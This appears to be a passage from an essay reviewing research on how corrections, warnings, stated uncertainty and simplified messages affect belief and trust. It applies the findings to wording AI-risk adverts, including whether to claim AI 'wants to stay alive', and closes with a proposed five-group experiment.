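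The pooled result was d = 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26), where d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracin, 2025) defends the pooling, partly because only 28% of the experiments measured both effects. But it also reports the correction effect by itself, d = 0.39 (interval 0.28 to 0.50). If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who read a correction believed the claim less strongly than about 65% of people who hadn't read one.

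That effect is modest, and the true one may be smaller. Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which the correction failed.

*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. Corrections didn't entirely remove the effect of the falsehood, but the remaining effect was tiny (r = −.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.1) and only just statistically significant. An earlier meta-analysis with 6,878 participants estimated the remaining effect at d = 0.75 to 1.06, around ten times as large. It is therefore fairly clear that some of a falsehood's effect usually survives correction, but much less clear how much.

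Walter and Tukachinsky also looked at what makes corrections work better or worse. A campaign that corrects itself has one advantage, because corrections did better when they came from the source of the falsehood. They did worse when:

- people had attributed the falsehood to a credible source
- they had heard it several times
- time had passed before the correction

A respected scientist who repeats a slogan for two years and then refines it would face all three of these problems. A physics teacher faces them too, but she has weeks of lessons and an exam to help her deal with them.

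### Attitudes can outlast the belief

Even a correction that people fully believe may not undo the falsehood's effect on their feelings. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments on negative claims about politicians. *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace* (Thorson and Stohler, 2022) describes one in which one group read an article containing a false claim about a candidate and its correction, another read the article without the correction, and a third saw neither the claim nor the correction. The correction eliminated belief in the claim, but people who read the correction still rated the candidate lower than people who never saw the claim.

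Thorson's doctoral dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2014), offers two explanations. A negative claim may have a stronger emotional effect than its correction, or people may reason that if somebody made this accusation, other accusations are probably true.

Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) report effect sizes in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*. They showed Americans mock social media posts about fictional candidates. Each participant saw some candidates with an accusation and a refutation, some with only an accusation, and some with neither. The analyses covered 437 people in the first experiment and 517 in the second.

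| Candidates with a refuted accusation, compared with candidates never accused | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings immediately after the posts | −0.56 | −0.50 |
| Ratings about half an hour later | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Ratings two days later | not measured | −0.27 |

These are also values of d, but Cohen and colleagues compared ratings made by the same participant, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.39 from the meta-analysis. Forgetting the refutation didn't seem to be the cause. The two-day effect was still −0.34 among people and candidates for whom participants later remembered exactly which posts they had seen.

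Other researchers have found no such effect. Cohen and colleagues cite work in which a retraction fully cancelled the effect of an accusation of immoral behaviour against someone who wasn't a politician. All of this research concerns judgements of people, so it may not carry over to AI. If the effect does occur with AI, a viewer could accept that AI systems have no survival instinct and still find them more sinister than she would have without the advert. A campaigner might welcome that, but the viewer would be acting on a feeling whose basis she had rejected.

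Whether a falsehood is negative or positive may affect whether its influence outlasts a correction. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, the effects of negative falsehoods persisted after a correction, while those of positive ones didn't. The corrections reduced both by about the same amount, but the negative claims had moved people further to begin with. Positive falsehoods can still backfire. In three experiments on false praise of a politician, Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler (2021) found that people punished him when they learned it was untrue.

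*Does truth matter to voters?* describes an experiment in which researchers refuted four of Donald Trump's statements. Participants believed the statements less, but they felt no differently about Trump and were just as likely to say they would vote for him. They also saw as many true statements of his as false ones, which may have limited the harm to his standing. The result offers some comfort to campaigners who fear that a correction will lose them supporters. It is less comforting for listeners, because a correction can change what they believe without changing a decision they made because of that belief.

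### How quickly a correction fades

Most of these experiments measure belief within minutes or days. During the Covid pandemic, political scientists followed people for longer. They gave Americans and Britons either four short articles debunking Covid myths, such as the claim that antibiotics cure the disease, or four unrelated articles. Then they asked both groups to rate the myths on a four-point scale, and asked again in the next round of the survey, two weeks to two months later.

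| | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| People in the first comparison | 2,397 | 3,147 |
| Drop in belief straight after reading | 0.227 | 0.248 |
| Largest drop in the next round that the data allow | 0.055 | 0.087 |

By the next round, the researchers could no longer detect any benefit. At most, about a quarter of the American effect and a third of the British effect remained. Reading the fact-checks twice made no measurable difference.

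But the participants were living through a pandemic between rounds and may have met the same myths every week, so the experiment can't distinguish people who forgot the correction from people who heard the myth again. Anyone who read a correction about AI's survival instinct and then watched a film about a murderous robot would also be meeting the myth again. A physics student rarely has this problem, because few people keep telling her that electrons travel in rings.

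### Whether a warning can replace the correction

A warning in the original advert reaches everyone who sees the advert, and reaches them before the petition. The best-known test is by Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang (2010), who warned people before they read a report containing a falsehood and its retraction. A specific warning explained in detail that people often keep relying on retracted information, which is known as the continued influence effect. This warning reduced reliance on the falsehood but didn't eliminate it. A general warning that the media don't always check facts before publishing reduced it less. Combining the specific warning with an alternative explanation worked better than the warning alone, but some reliance remained.

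These readers received both the warning and the retraction, so the experiment doesn't show what a warning does by itself. It suggests that "this advert simplifies" would be weak protection compared with naming the false part.

*How to Unring the Bell*, an earlier meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy, found that rebuttals after a falsehood worked better than forewarnings. Corrections of all kinds had a moderate effect on average, and they had less effect in politics and marketing than in health. AI risk adverts arguably belong to both of the weaker categories.

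An advance message that states the truth can do better than one that only tells people to be careful. *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively* tested a World Health Organization graphic about hot baths on 1,543 people, showing it before or after a false post. The graphic reduced belief that a hot bath raises your body temperature by an estimated 0.40 when it came first and 0.46 when it came afterwards, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This is encouraging for adverts that include the careful version from the start.

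The same graphic had no effect in either position on the belief that a hot bath prevents Covid. People can stop believing a premise and still believe the conclusion. A viewer who stops believing that AI has a survival instinct might still trust a system that says it is happy to be switched off.

Research on eyewitnesses is more favourable to warnings. According to *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, many kinds of warning reliably reduce how much misleading reports influence people's memories, and they can work whether they come before or after the report. But a witness who distrusts a report can rely on her own memory of the event, which has no equivalent for someone who has just heard of AI risk for the first time.

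Warnings can also make people doubt things that are true. *Effects of inoculation interventions on impressions of mock political candidates*, a preprint reporting 11 studies, found that videos and games that teach people to spot manipulation, such as emotionally charged language, made them less responsive to accusations against politicians. The effect was small when the accusation had been clearly refuted and strongest when nobody could tell whether it was true, as some such accusations presumably are. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested fact-checks, media literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation in three countries. In the United States and Poland, almost all of these reduced belief in false claims, but they largely reduced belief in true ones as well. None had a statistically significant effect in Hong Kong. A campaign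 that tells viewers to be on their guard without saying against what could have the same effect as the interventions in the United States and Poland.

### What happens when speakers admit uncertainty

In a study of 5,780 people, giving a numerical range with a figure had only a minor effect on trust, although campaigners often suspect that hedges make them less believable. The study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), consisted of four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website. Some people read a figure by itself, such as a fall of 116,000 in British unemployment. Others also read that the true figure could be anywhere from 17,000 to 215,000, or that it might be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, and the drop in trust came mostly from the wording without numbers.

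In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison for Covid statistics with 10,519 people. Giving a range made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but did not change how people saw its source. Saying only that uncertainty existed could lower trust in both the number and its source.

Not everyone responds like the average reader, though. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews older studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as the opposite. In two studies reported in *Individual Uncertainty and the Uncertainty of Science*, readers who better understood that a finding was tentative found the text less credible. This could mean that honesty about uncertainty reduces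 trust, or just that readers correctly give less weight to weak evidence.

So a campaign may lose less trust by saying "some experts put the chance at one in a thousand and others at one in five" than by saying "nobody really knows". However, these experiments used ordinary statistical ranges, and people might react quite differently to a range that wide from experts who disagree about the whole argument.

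### Simple texts make readers feel expert

A simplification can do harm without containing anything false. Lisa Scharrer, Rainer Bromme and their colleagues have studied what they call the easiness effect. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an experiment in which non-experts read arguments about medical questions. Some versions were full of technical terms, and others used everyday words instead. The questions were equally complicated in both, and nobody without medical training could have judged them reliably.

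*A new dimension of simplified science communication*, a 2025 study of animated videos, summarises about a decade of research on simplified science writing. This research has repeatedly found that people who read the easy version agreed with its claim more, were more confident in their own judgement and were less interested in asking an expert, though not every study measured all three effects.

This is a problem for the idea that a simple message is a first lesson. Arnold hopes that five words can get people to look for more, but readers who feel they already understand have less reason to look. A physics pupil may feel the same about the planetary model of the atom, but if she is still enrolled, she will be taught the next lesson anyway.

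The obvious remedy is a note saying that the subject is more complicated than it sounds, but researchers have tested such notes much less than the effect itself. The results on uncertainty suggest that a vague note would reduce trust somewhat, while a specific one, such as "researchers disagree about how likely this is, and here is why", would give readers a reason to keep reading. A specific note would also be more useful than putting the jargon back in, because nobody in these studies understood more when the text was harder. Harder text made readers more cautious because they noticed that they were lost.

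### The mask statements

The American government's early advice on masks is a rare case in which a correction reached almost everybody. On 29 February 2020, the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that they were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching" the coronavirus, but that doctors and nurses who couldn't get them would be at risk. On 8 March, Anthony Fauci said on television that there was no reason for people to walk around with a mask. On 3 April, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended cloth face coverings in public.

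In June, Fauci explained that health officials had worried about shortages and wanted to keep masks for medical staff. He has also said that scientists learned more in the meantime, particularly about people who spread the virus without symptoms. Critics treat the first explanation as a confession of lying. The second describes a sincere mistake, which is morally different from a lie, and both explanations could be true. Either way, officials could have said in February that "hospitals are short of masks, so please leave them for doctors and nurses," and they would not have had to retract it in April.

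More Americans came to follow the new advice. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share who said they wore a mask in shops all or most of the time rose from 65% in June to 85% in August. But many states and shops had started to require masks by then, so the increase isn't clear evidence that people changed their beliefs.

The effect of the mask reversal on trust is harder to measure. Polls by the health research organisation KFF found that 78% of Americans trusted Fauci to give reliable information about the virus in April 2020, and 68% in September. Among Republicans the share fell from 77% to 48%, while among Democrats it rose from 80% to 86%. Both groups had heard the same statements about masks. If the reversal had been the main cause, trust would probably have fallen at least slightly among Democrats too, so partisan conflict, including Trump's public criticism of Fauci, looks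 like the bigger factor. Republicans may still have held the reversal against him more than Democrats did, or heard about it more often. No poll can settle this, because no group of Americans lived through the same year without the February advice.

Asking people for their own reasons doesn't solve the problem either. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about Covid vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about Covid had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 91% blamed incomprehensible communication and about 61% said that key information was missing. These complaints deserve attention, but people often misjudge what changed their minds, and someone who already distrusts vaccines has an incentive to blame scientists and politicians.

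An experiment avoids these difficulties. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues randomly gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a vaccine. Some were vague and reassuring, and others were open about its good or bad features. People who read about the drawbacks were less willing to take the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. The vague version didn't raise acceptance, and led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

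Openness therefore has a real and immediate drawback for a campaigner. But this experiment is also the best evidence against assuming that keeping quiet will at least persuade people, because the reassuring message reduced trust without winning more people over. The result is relevant to Lepoutre's argument that honesty can also damage trust, although the authorities in the experiment were vague rather than deceptive, and nobody later exposed them.

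### Additions and AI risk

The warehouse experiment and most of its successors test what happens when a falsehood is later retracted, so they provide little evidence about omissions. The experiments on vaccines and on numerical ranges are more relevant because they compare a message that leaves something out with one that includes it. But each version went to different people, so these experiments don't show what happens when the same person gets the short version first and the rest months later.

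Adding missing information should be easier than correcting a false belief, unless the listener has already filled the gap with a wrong guess that the later message must correct. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020) points out that people can form false beliefs even when they have encountered only true information. Students who thought a car's tyres protected them from lightning may have done so.

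None of these experiments used a message about AI risk. Wilson's pilot did, but it didn't retract anything, and each text had only about 25 readers if he divided his participants evenly. A proper test might show five groups of people:

- the advert that says AI "wants to stay alive"
- the same advert with a line saying that AI has no survival instinct
- the same advert, followed a week later by a correction
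- "AI may resist shutdown", followed a week later by the reason
- "AI may resist shutdown so that it can finish its task"

A month later, the researchers would ask everyone why an AI system might resist, whether they support regulation, and how much they trust the campaign.

The test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, a researcher needs roughly 16/d² people in each. Detecting an effect as big as the average correction (0.39) takes about 105 people per group, but detecting one as small as the remainder Walter and Tukachinsky found (0.1) takes about 1,600, or 8,000 for all five groups. An advocacy organisation that reaches millions of people could probably afford that, and it would learn whether the accurate advert does any worse than the false one before deciding which to run.
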